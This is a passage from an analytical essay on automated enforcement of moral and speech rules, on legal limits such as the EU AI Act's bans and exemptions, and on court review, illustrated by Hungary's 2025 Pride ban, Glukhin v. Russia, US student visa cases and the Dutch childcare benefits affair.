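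A lottery leaves no room for mercy, but Custers wants officers to be able to show it. He proposes a "comply-or-explain" principle, under which officers normally enforce the rule but may depart from it if they give a reason. Software would record the departures to help keep decisions consistent. Officers could then excuse a man who speeds to hospital with his wife in labour. Unless somebody independent compares their explanations, they could also excuse the mayor's friends.

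Gaps in enforcement help only people who can use them safely. Bambauer (2012) observes that leaky internet censorship still works because, even in authoritarian countries, few people use tools to get around it. Using the tools can also draw attention to the user. A government could therefore leave many breaches unpunished and still silence most of its critics, if they don't know who will be caught and the penalty is frightening enough. So the severity of penalties matters as well as how often they are imposed.

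### Whether there can be a right to break the law

According to Fallon (2024), in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches in the United States, gives no protection against a device that reveals only illegal conduct. A detector accurate enough to leave innocent people alone would therefore escape constitutional control. Fallon argues that because some lawbreaking benefits society and procedural safeguards are not enough, the constitution should protect a certain amount of lawbreaking.

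Germany's constitutional court has often objected to surveillance that catches many innocent people, but this objection also weakens as the technology gets more precise. A German argument from 2019 therefore proposes a new basis for objecting, a "right to violate the law". The court came close to this idea in December 2018, when it ruled on automatic number-plate checks and said that members of a free community should not have to account constantly for their good conduct.

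Custers rejects a literal right to break the law as an oxymoron, because rules are pointless if people can choose which ones to follow. He would rather give officers a right not to enforce the law. His disagreement with Fallon is smaller than it sounds, since a constitution can restrict the state without approving of the offence. Limitation periods already do this by preventing the state from prosecuting a theft after a set number of years, without giving anyone a right to steal.

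Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, also denies that there is a right to deviate, but thinks people must still be able to do so. He criticises two ideals that AI seems to make achievable: laws precise enough to give one correct answer in every situation, and complete compliance with them. For Günther, following a rule means understanding it, judging how it applies and being free to do otherwise. That freedom is why we can hold people responsible for what they do. In a democracy, the people who follow the rules are also entitled to demand reasons from those who make them.

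Günther argues that if machines took over the work of complying, people would gradually lose their capacity for moral judgement, including their ability to criticise the rules. He supports this prediction with other theorists' work, not with experiments. More immediately, he argues that if microdirectives give every citizen different instructions and nobody knows what the others have received, people will find it hard to unite against these instructions. His concern is how far automation goes, and he does not oppose all of it. He sees little wrong, for example, with a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit.

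### Limits that a legislature could set

A legislature could begin by listing offences that software may not enforce. Custers suggests that society should decide which rules need unconditional compliance and which should never face perfect enforcement. Insult, blasphemy, dress and peaceful assembly are obvious candidates for the second group. Unlike a ban on a particular tool, such as facial recognition, this kind of list applies whatever technology the police use. Legislatures sometimes consider such limits. In 2018 Iowa's Senate voted to ban traffic enforcement cameras, and one argument for the ban was that drivers deserve "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. The state's House of Representatives preferred to regulate the cameras.

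Where automation is allowed, a cap could limit how many violations it detects. Hartzog and colleagues argue that governments should preserve some inefficiency, because legislators often write laws assuming that officers will be lenient. Suppose officers used to fine one degrading remark in fifty. A 200-euro fine then cost speakers an average of 4 euros per remark. If cameras catch every remark, the average rises to 200 euros, although no councillor has voted for a harsher law. The city could cut the fine to 4 euros, but it would still have a list of everyone who had insulted a councillor. The cap therefore has to limit how many people the city identifies as well as how many it fines.

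The city could base the number of fines on its capacity to hear appeals. If people appeal one fine in ten and each hearing takes twenty minutes, as before, the city could issue about 1,050 fines a week for each full-time adjudicator. To fine more people, it would have to pay for more hearings.

The law could also require a warning before any penalty, which would help people who didn't know the rule and give a protester time to find a lawyer. But Iran's text messages show that a warning can itself be a means of control. A warning would do less harm if the authority deleted the record after a short period and told the recipient how to challenge the rule itself.

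Finally, permission to automate a rule could expire unless the legislature renewed it. The rule's supporters would then have to win a new vote, instead of its opponents having to win a repeal. Custers reports that Dutch laws are amended every five years on average, which suggests that a permission lasting longer than that may outlast the conditions that justified it. Expiry dates often fail, though. The US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, but made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

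Somebody has to maintain all of these limits. Software that stopped issuing fines at the cap would probably keep a careless city within it. An official who wanted to get round the cap could use searches to identify critics without fining them, so an independent auditor would have to inspect searches as well as penalties. A government that controls the legislature and the auditors could abolish the cap.

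Günther recalls how Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The plan worked because the crew did not untie him when he asked. A legislature that limits its own powers likewise needs judges and officials who will enforce those limits when it changes its mind.

A shortage of police officers used to limit enforcement, and no vote could end it overnight. The closest modern equivalent is not to build the equipment. When permission to automate expires, the law could require the city to take down the cameras and separate the databases as well as switch off the software. A later government would have to buy and connect everything again, which would take time and be hard to hide, though it would take much less time in a city that already had traffic cameras.

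## Legal bans on surveillance and scoring, and their exemptions

A legislature that does not trust future officials with a camera network can ban particular uses of it. Such a ban protects people early in the enforcement process. If the police may not run facial recognition on a crowd, the people in it stay anonymous without having to complain or even know that anyone wanted to scan them. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that prohibits a short list of AI practices. Older human rights law applies whenever a government restricts speech or protest, with or without software.

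### Morals as a permitted reason

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most states have joined, lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction is set out in law, pursues an aim listed in the treaty, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) lists the aims permitted under Article 19(3) as protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Article 21 of the Covenant, on peaceful assembly, also allows restrictions to protect morals, as do Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

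An ethical mandate therefore meets the condition about aims almost automatically. The councillors who passed the ordinance against degrading speech can cite the protection of morals, or of the reputations of the people insulted. Their opponents have to show that the ordinance is too vague to count as law, unnecessary, or disproportionate.

The word "degrading" is vague, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has warned states against vague restrictions. Replacing the word with a score of 0.8 is more precise for the machine, but the woman with the placard still can't work out beforehand what score she will get. Wisniak observes that automated moderation on online platforms is often too opaque for anyone to show that it meets the three conditions.

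A city could fix the ordinance's vagueness by publishing a list of forbidden words, so the dispute is mostly about whether the ordinance is necessary. A narrower rule against threats might protect councillors well enough. Identifying every speaker may also be disproportionate to the offence a placard causes. The Committee has said that states should never use restrictions to silence criticism of the government, as the city does when it fines her under the ordinance.

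Courts have varied in how closely they examine a government's claims about morals. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Britain to seize a book for schoolchildren that discussed sex. It reasoned that European countries did not share one conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge. The Court was much less deferential in *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), holding that morals could not justify fining activists under Russia's ban on "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations".

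The UN Committee holds that a restriction based on morals must not rest on a single tradition. This is a strong argument against Iran's dress code. Iran has ratified the Covenant, but it has not accepted the procedure that would let an Iranian woman take her own complaint to the Committee.

A moral rule can meet all three conditions if it is narrow. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to ban, among other things, systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Its preamble states that the ban interferes with free expression but is "closely tailored". The ban on these images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it still allows cartoonish ones, such as a satirical drawing of a naked minister.

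Necessity and proportionality tests leave a lot to judgement, though, and a police chief planning for tomorrow's protest can usually convince himself that his methods are proportionate. A ban on a specific method takes that decision away from him.

### What the AI Act forbids

The Act's ban on social scoring covers less automated moral enforcement than its name suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only if all its conditions are met together. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must lead to worse treatment. That treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

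If the city counted each resident's flagged remarks over a year and moved the worst offenders down the waiting list for council flats, that would be social scoring, because insulting a councillor has nothing to do with housing. A 200-euro fine for one placard probably would not be social scoring, because the city builds up no score and punishes the remark itself. If the city raised the fine for repeat offenders, the woman could argue that the increase was disproportionate, but she would then be back to arguing about necessity, which a ban is supposed to avoid.

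The ban on facial recognition is more specific and prohibits the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Such a system compares the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database. "Real-time" covers live footage and short delays, so the police can't avoid the ban by briefly delaying the comparison. Publicly accessible spaces include squares and shopping centres, but not websites.

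There are three exceptions. The police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows them to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to look for people suspected of certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. *Recital 35*, on the European Commission's website, requires a judge or an independent authority to authorise each use. In urgent cases the police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

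The exemptions do not cover insults, dress code violations or unannounced protests. But the listed crimes include sabotage and environmental crime as well as murder and terrorism, and a prosecutor might describe a disruptive protest as sabotage. National law sets the maximum sentence, so a government can raise a penalty to reach the four-year threshold.

The exceptions also allow the police to own the equipment. A live system searching for one kidnapped child has to check every face that passes the camera, and it could search for protesters instead if somebody loaded a different list of faces. The ban therefore depends on rules about how the system is used, which are a weaker protection than never installing it.

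### Identifying people afterwards

The Act treats identification from recordings much more leniently, classing it as a "high-risk" use that is lawful if the police meet certain duties. *Article 26* on the European Commission's website sets out most of these duties.

| | Live identification in public places | Later identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
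| Which suspects | Those suspected of listed crimes that carry a maximum of at least four years | Those suspected of any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | Before use, or requested within 24 hours if urgent | Before use or requested within 48 hours, but not needed to identify a suspect for the first time |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

If an authority refuses permission for a later search, the police must stop at once and delete the data. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not base a decision that has harmful legal effects on someone on a match alone. They must record each use in the police file and send regulators an annual report.

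The distinction would matter in a case like Nikolay Glukhin's, where the police used facial recognition to identify him from online pictures and then to find him. Police in an EU country who used live facial recognition to find someone like him would break the ban, because failing to give notice of a protest is not a listed crime. Identifying him from the pictures would be easier to defend, because the police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, such as a photograph of a man carrying a cardboard figure. His lawyers could reply that Article 26 refers to criminal offences while his was administrative, but a government could defeat that argument by making the offence a crime.

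For someone deciding whether to join a protest, it makes little difference whether the police identify her on the spot or the next morning. The ban on live identification does stop officers from picking people out and arresting them during the protest. Hungary may have breached it by using facial recognition against people at banned Pride events, according to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026).

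The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) summarise several other bans in the EU's AI Act that affect dissent. Nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or religion, or build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. But software can still infer a protester's politics from the words on her placard, which are not biometric data, and a government that already holds everyone's passport photograph can build a database without scraping. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, but under the guidelines this ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences.

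The distinction between criminal and administrative offences also mattered in the European Commission's first review of the bans, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission decided not to add cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowds to the high-risk list, mainly because administrative offences have milder consequences than crimes. That reasoning makes sense for speeding, but it would be a poor guide to moral rules, since authorities often punish protest and insult with administrative fines too.

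### Which duties apply now

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes biometric and police systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require police forces to get authorisation for later identification, report it each year, keep the system's logs or assign competent people to oversee it.

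Public authorities have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems that they put into service before the new start date and do not significantly redesign. A police force that buys facial recognition software in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before these duties applied. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. That may justify the delay for companies, but a court could authorise police searches without waiting for a technical standard.

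In the meantime, an EU directive on police data, which countries had to adopt by 2018, allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Like the necessity condition in human rights law, it leaves the police to judge first whether the processing is necessary.

Enforcement of the bans has also been slow. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that nobody had announced any action under them and that countries had divided enforcement among many authorities. The Forum dates the power to enforce the bans to August 2025 and the Commission's review dates it to August 2026, probably because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect a year before its chapter on inspections. In May 2026 governments were still choosing their supervisors, and the Commission acknowledged that it had little practical experience on which to judge the bans.

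### The national security exclusion

Even the bans don't apply to AI systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, according to *Article 2*, also on Mishcon de Reya's site. The exclusion covers any type of organisation, so a security service could run live facial recognition at a demonstration, or hire a company to do it, without breaching the Act. If the police then used the same system to fine the demonstrators, it would no longer serve national security exclusively and the Act would apply, but the demonstrators would have trouble finding out who had used the system.

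The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Prabu and Wisniak point out that Article 3(2) of the treaty contains a similar exclusion. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect human rights law. The treaty also has no list of banned practices. States are asked to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, so a government can join without prohibiting anything.

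Much therefore depends on what counts as national security. EU legislation doesn't define it, but the EU's Court of Justice has, in cases about phone and internet records. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court described it as protecting the state's essential functions against activities that could seriously destabilise its fundamental structures, such as terrorism. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it said a government may order companies to keep everyone's data on national security grounds only if concrete circumstances show that the threat is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for a limited time. The Court has also refused to treat even very serious crime as a threat to national security.

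By these standards, neither the woman with her placard nor an unregistered march threatens national security. An EU government could not credibly argue, as the Iranian newspaper Kayhan does, that bareheaded women endanger the state.

It is less certain that the Court would apply the same limits to the AI Act. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that governments that make phone companies retain data cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security. But the AI Act's national security exclusion explicitly covers private companies. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a future ruling might bring the Act into line with the earlier cases. The same analysis describes national security as difficult to separate in practice from public security, which is ordinary police work and falls under the Act.

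Governments have already stretched "national security" to cover welfare software. Prabu and Wisniak describe BOSCO, a Spanish program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. When a civil society group asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused on national security grounds, and Spain's Supreme Court did not order it to hand over the code until 2025. Serbia gave the same reason for refusing to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used in social services. Officials willing to make this claim about welfare software can easily make it about cameras at a protest.

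### Camera networks in the United States

American law protects dissent mainly by protecting speech. A U.S. court would probably strike down the city's ordinance, as the Supreme Court did with the Texas ban on flag burning. But Congress has passed no general law on how the police may use facial recognition or number-plate readers, and the Fourth Amendment gives limited protection to people in public.

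Camera networks have grown in this gap. Flock Safety, a private company, sells cameras that record passing cars, and police forces can search one another's records. Cavedon and Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, argue that Flock promised to read number plates but has built a system that can track dissenters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies had searched Flock's network in connection with protests.

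Police can use these searches against protesters even where no rule bans protesting. An officer can find out whose cars were parked near a demonstration and then look for an unpaid fine or an expired licence. The driver may never learn why the police investigated her, and a court that hears the case will see only the unpaid fine or expired licence.

Some states and cities have passed their own surveillance laws. New Hampshire requires police to delete most license plate records within three minutes, and San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. A deletion rule is a strong safeguard because officials cannot later search records that no longer exist. But a New Hampshire driver loses this protection when she enters a state without such a rule.

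The AI Act's ban on live biometric identification would not stop a network like Flock's or an app like Iran's Nazer, because a number plate is not a biometric feature. In Europe, limits on such systems come from data protection law and constitutional rulings, such as Germany's 2018 ruling on plate checks.

### Who obeys a ban

A ban works best against a careless authority. If a city's purchasing office asks for a system that scores residents, the city's lawyers can point to the sentence in the EU AI Act that bans social scoring. Suppliers also have good reason to refuse, because breaking one of the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

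The threat of fines is weaker for police forces, because the EU AI Act lets each country decide whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. If an official secretly scans a crowd, the people scanned don't know to complain. Proving a violation requires evidence, but the Act's duty to keep logs does not start until December 2027. To catch violations before then, inspectors would need access to search records and the right to visit unannounced.

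A government that controls its own regulators can ignore a ban on surveillance or scoring, or reclassify the work as national security. The European Commission can take EU members to the Court of Justice, which can fine a state that disobeys its judgment, but no outside body has comparable power over Iran or Russia.

The national security exclusion is harder to defend than the exceptions for kidnapping or murder. It frees security services, which have often treated political movements as threats, from the ban without requiring a judge's permission, an annual report or even a public statement that they use such systems. Governments need some secrecy to catch spies and terrorists, but the legislature could keep operational details secret and still require a judge to approve each live search. The Act already requires this when police search for terrorists, so a security service looking for the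 same people could reasonably meet the same condition.

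## Review by courts

In most countries, judges are responsible for making officials obey a ban they have ignored. Judicial review is a court's power to test a law or an official decision against higher law, such as a constitution or a treaty, and to set it aside. This power covers the rule itself, so a constitutional court could decide that the city had no right to pass the ordinance against degrading speech.

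### What a court needs

A court can't act until someone brings it a case, and most courts hear only people whom a measure has directly affected. A woman fined by a city for holding a placard can sue, but a neighbour who stays home from protests after reading about the fine will find it harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared that the government was intercepting their calls abroad could not sue, because they could not show that it was. Under such a rule, the better officials hide a surveillance programme, the fewer people can sue over it. European Union law partly avoids the problem by letting the European Commission sue a member state without first finding a victim.

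The judge then needs a higher law to apply. A city ordinance is fairly easy to challenge, because national law, the constitution and treaties all outrank it. An act of parliament is harder to challenge. British judges, for example, can declare that an act violates human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it.

Automation makes the facts harder to establish. The city may say that a company owns its classifier and keeps the design secret, and the police may refuse to say whether they searched for a particular face. Even a judge who sees all the evidence has to find a remedy that reaches beyond the individual case, since cancelling one fine leaves the classifier's cut-off at 0.8 for the next speaker. Courts also have no police force of their own, so a judgment changes little unless the government obeys it.

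### How Hungary banned Pride

In June 2021 Hungary's parliament passed a law, officially aimed at paedophiles, that also restricted what people under 18 could see about homosexuality and changing gender. Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, presented it as child protection. In February 2025 he told the organisers of Budapest Pride, an annual LGBT march, not to bother preparing for that year's march. On 18 March parliament let the police ban any assembly that displayed the content the 2021 law kept from children.

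Parliament amended the constitution the following month, placing child protection above every other constitutional right except the right to life (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Judges normally weigh a moral aim against freedom of assembly, but the amendment decided the outcome in advance. Orbán's party could pass the amendment because its coalition held two-thirds of the seats.

Three Hungarian rights groups, Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, described the penalties to the UN in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025). Anyone who joined a banned march risked a fine of up to 500 euros. After 30 days the state could collect the fine like a tax, even if the person had appealed, and nobody could choose community service or jail instead of paying. That prevented the kind of protest Rawls described, in which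 people openly accept punishment to make their point. Organisers of a banned march, and anyone who covered their face at any assembly, risked up to a year in prison.

The police could already use facial recognition in criminal investigations and, from 2024, for petty offences that carried a jail term. The 2025 law extended it to every petty offence, including joining a banned march. An officer takes an image of a face from street cameras or police footage and sends it to a system run by the energy ministry. The system converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with a national register and returns the five closest matches. The police then choose a suspect from those five.

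Whether the EU's AI Act allowed this depended on when the search took place. The Act bans live facial recognition for such offences but not later identification from recordings, as a Commission spokesperson said, according to Biometric Update. Hungarian law seemed to comply, since the police had to open a formal proceeding before requesting a search. But the three rights groups pointed out that the law required no judge's permission and didn't limit how many people one proceeding could cover. Officers could therefore open a proceeding during a march and search for faces while people were still walking. EDRi's open letter *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* made a similar argument and urged the Commission to intervene.

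The argument is good because the ban also covers short delays. Its weakness is that nobody outside the government knew how fast the system worked. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the authorities for the system's processing speed, accuracy and even brand name, but they refused to say. No court has ruled on the question. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by a group that helped to organise the opposition, notes that a year later the use of the technology "remains unchallenged".

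### The police and the supreme court

Hungary's own courts were open to protesters throughout. Four civil society groups that wanted to hold a march for LGBT equality challenged each police ban in the Kúria, the supreme court, which is the only court that hears such disputes. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records the result.

| Police decision in 2025 | Kúria's answer |
|---|---|
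| 26 May: ban, because the march resembled earlier Prides | 31 May: overturned, because the police had not shown facts to support it |
| 3 June: new ban, citing photographs and videos of past Prides | 11 June: overturned, because the evidence was not valid |
| 13 June: new ban, partly because the march supported trans rights | 20 June: upheld |
| 21 June: ban on a replacement march against the previous ban | 27 June: overturned, because the police had shown only a "plausible link" |
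| 28 June: new ban, on the day of the march | 3 July: upheld |

The Kúria took only five to eight days to rule each time and overturned three of the five bans, but the groups never got permission in time to hold the march. After the police lost on 31 May, they allowed the march only a few hours before it was due to start. The organisers postponed it because they could not run it safely at such short notice. The police treated the new date as a new application and banned the march again.

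The main problem was the remedy. Each time the Kúria overturned a ban, it told the police to decide again, so they could look for a better reason. If the court had been able to authorise the march itself, the victory on 27 June would have allowed it to go ahead legally on 28 June.

Repeated attempts also gave the police practice in using the law. By 20 June they had persuaded the judges that discussing transgender issues broke the new rule. In July the Kúria upheld a ban on a celebration of human rights treaties, which the police had justified by naming a trans speaker and a gay organiser. In September the police in Pécs, a city in the south, banned an assembly for World Animal Day because its organiser had close ties to the local Pride. The police were now using a rule about what children might see to decide who could hold a public meeting. The Kúria could correct errors in applying the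 rule, such as weak evidence, but it treated the rule itself as binding.

### The march and the cameras

The Budapest city council joined Budapest Pride as an organiser, and the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, argued that a municipal event needed no permission under the Assembly Act. The police banned the march on 19 June, and nobody asked a court to review the ban. The march went ahead on 28 June with more than 100,000 people according to AP (2026), or 350,000 to 400,000 according to the organisers.

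The police then announced that they would not pursue the marchers. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* says the police cited legal uncertainty. The size of the crowd probably mattered too. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union had earlier asked the police how they would process thousands of identified demonstrators at once, and they replied only that related cases could be merged.

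It is unclear whether the police used facial recognition on anyone in the crowd. ECNL reports that observers spotted facial recognition vans at the Budapest march and at Pécs Pride in October, which suggests that the police had equipment in place. But no public evidence shows that they matched a marcher's face to a name. A facial recognition search requires an open proceeding, and the police opened none against the Budapest marchers, so they had less legal basis to run one. But they did investigate the mayor, and might have used that case to justify searches. The police say they keep no figures on wrongful identifications, so official statistics will not show whether searches took place.

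Prosecutors instead pursued the organisers, charging Karácsony on 28 January 2026 and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the banned march in Pécs, in February. In both cases they asked for a fine without a trial. In March the two district courts suspended the cases and asked the Constitutional Court whether the law was clear enough and compatible with international and EU law. The judges were the first to stop the prosecutions, if only temporarily, and they took some professional risk because Orbán was still in power.

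### What the EU court decided

The case that brought down much of the 2021 law began long before the Pride ban. According to *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026), the Commission opened proceedings in July 2021, a month after parliament passed the law, but filed its case at the EU's Court of Justice only in December 2022. The Court held a hearing in November 2024 and ruled on 21 April 2026. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament intervened on the Commission's side, a number that Lobina and Martínez (2026) call unprecedented.

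The Court can't repeal a national law in a case like this, although news reports said it had struck the law down. It declares a breach, and the state must then change its law or face financial penalties in a further case. According to *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the Court found that the restrictions on "portrayal or promotion" violated EU rules on services and media, and the rights to dignity, private life, free expression and equal treatment. It also found that they breached Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the Union's founding values. This was the first time the Court had found a separate breach of that article in a case against a member state. Another part of the law, which widened access to the criminal records of sex offenders, broke data protection rules because it did not say precisely enough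 who could see the records.

The Court accepted that protecting children can justify restricting what media companies show, and that each country has some freedom to decide what harms a child. But Hungary's law assumed that any depiction of homosexuality or gender change was harmful, whatever its content. The Court held that the law stigmatised people for who they are and struck at the essence of their rights, so no aim could justify it. Hungary could protect children from unsuitable programmes without it. In Glukhin's case, the Moscow courts never assessed the rule itself in this way.

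The judgment did not decide whether Hungary could ban Pride or use facial recognition to identify marchers, because the Commission had filed its case more than two years before either measure existed. De Groot concludes that the Pride ban would also violate Article 2, which seems right because the ban took its content from the clause that the Court condemned. That reasoning does not extend to facial recognition, since a government could comply with the judgment and still scan the crowd at a march it had banned for some other reason.

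### What the court did and what the voters did

Nine days before the ruling, Orbán had lost an election after 16 years in office. His successor, Péter Magyar of the centre-right Tisza party, took over in May with a two-thirds majority. The ruling and the election came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, but the later decisions give some clues.

On 29 May the Budapest police said they would allow the 2026 march, according to Washington Blade's *Hungarian authorities lift Budapest Pride ban* (2026). The law still gave them the power to ban it. Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, reports that Szabolcs Hegyi, a legal expert at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, suspects the police banned the 2025 march on Orbán's instructions and did not ban the next one because the government had changed. The police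 could also have been following the ruling, but they had treated a similar march quite differently a year earlier under the same law.

On 4 June, months before parliament had amended the law, prosecutors openly relied on the Court's ruling to drop the charges against Karácsony and Buzás-Hábel. 444.hu's *A Pécs Pride szervezőjével szemben is ejtették a vádat* (2026) reports that, in the Pécs case, they reasoned that national courts must put EU law first, that the police had banned the march under a rule that broke EU law, and that organising it had therefore not been a crime.

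The government then submitted a bill on 14 September, and parliament passed it on 13 October by 139 votes to 51, according to Wells (2026) in *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán*. The bill removes the restrictions on "portrayal" and "promotion" from the laws on child protection, media, advertising and education. Magyar had been cautious about LGBT rights during his campaign, so without the judgment he might well have left the subject alone. He also had a financial reason to get on with the EU, which had withheld billions of euros from Orbán's government over corruption and the rule of law.

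The gaps in the bill fit this explanation, since it dealt only with the areas that the Court had examined. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) found that the bill left the constitution, a similar clause in the Family Protection Act and the restrictions in the Assembly Act unchanged. Because the Assembly Act relies on the child protection law to define forbidden content, its ban may now cover very little. But a later parliament could revive the ban by restoring a few words to the child protection law. The bill, as Human Rights Watch describes it, also does not address the use of facial recognition for petty offences.

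The election probably determined whether Hungary would obey the Pride judgment, though the Court decided much of what that required. Orbán's government might have failed to carry it out, as it had with an earlier judgment on asylum. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary 200 million euros for that failure, plus a million for every further day of delay, and his government let the daily penalty accumulate.

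Judges and voters both acted too late to protect the people who marched in 2025. Amnesty International's *Hungary*, a joint statement with three other organisations, credits the organisers' courage and the hundreds of thousands who came. That probably explains why nobody in the Budapest crowd was fined, but it overstates the marchers' role in the prosecutors' decision to drop the charges.

### A judgment against a state that had left

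Nikolay Glukhin's case against Russia met most of the conditions for court review. He could sue because he had been fined, and the judges could apply the European Convention on Human Rights as higher law because it still bound Russia when the events took place in 2019. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, but the European Court of Human Rights could still judge events before 16 September of that year.

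The most useful part of the case for other protesters is how the judges handled the facts. Russia did not admit to using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require the police to record when they used it. The Court nonetheless accepted that the police had used it, because they had identified Glukhin remarkably quickly from pictures online, the government had offered no other explanation, and he had no realistic way to get better evidence. A Hungarian marcher who suspected a secret facial recognition search might make the same argument, though she would need some sign that the police had identified her.

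In July 2023 the Court ordered Russia to pay Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages, plus his costs. Russia had already passed a law in June 2022 against carrying out any of the Court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, so the victory was mostly symbolic for Glukhin. In practice the judgment still binds later cases, because the Court will apply the same reasoning to the 46 countries that remain under its jurisdiction, and some of their governments comply with its rulings.

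### Foreign students in the United States

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas, and would cancel the visas of those it found. The programme was called "Catch and Revoke". Around the same time, immigration officers began arresting students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests or written in support of them.

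The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), some of its local chapters and the Middle East Studies Association sued that month. Because the organisations sued, foreign lecturers who had stopped speaking in public out of fear did not have to identify themselves to the government by suing alone. Judge William Young of the federal court in Boston heard evidence in July and ruled for the organisations on 30 September 2025. He held that the constitution protects the free speech of non-citizens lawfully in the country, and that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had set out to frighten them into silence.

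AI played a small part in the case that the organisations proved. A Homeland Security official testified that a team of analysts had worked through about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous authors publish profiles of people they accuse of hating Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on only a fraction of these people. The judge concluded that the officials had picked out a few critics for public punishment so that others would keep quiet, rather than trying to deport them all. He did not decide whether AI screening was lawful. A government can use this tactic without software, although software could help it find more people to target. A separate lawsuit, which three American trade unions filed in New York in October 2025, challenges the online surveillance more directly.

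Judge Young announced his remedy in January 2026. It protects only people who were members of the organisations that sued during the case. If the government changes a member's immigration status, courts must presume that it is punishing that person for speaking unless the government proves otherwise. Students therefore do not have to prove an official's motive. As a trial judge's order, the remedy was open to appeal.

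Whether a court will hear a challenge can depend on where the case starts. The same month, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate whom officers had detained over his activism. It held that the trial judge who had ordered his release had no power to hear the challenge, because immigration law requires such complaints to go through the immigration system first. The court did not decide whether the government had violated Khalil's freedom of speech, and he would have to wait to argue that claim.

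### Dutch judges and the childcare benefits

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows what can happen when independent judges trust an automated enforcement system too much, although it involved no protest. The tax office, under political pressure to stop fraud, used a self-learning risk model to select benefit claims for officials to check. For several years the model took account of whether a parent was a Dutch citizen. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office demanded the whole year's benefit back. Many families were told to repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over trivial mistakes.

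Parents challenged these demands in court, but for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld them because its judges read the law as leaving officials no choice. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the tax office could reduce the amount demanded in proportion to the mistake. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so the judges could have adopted this more lenient reading much earlier. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

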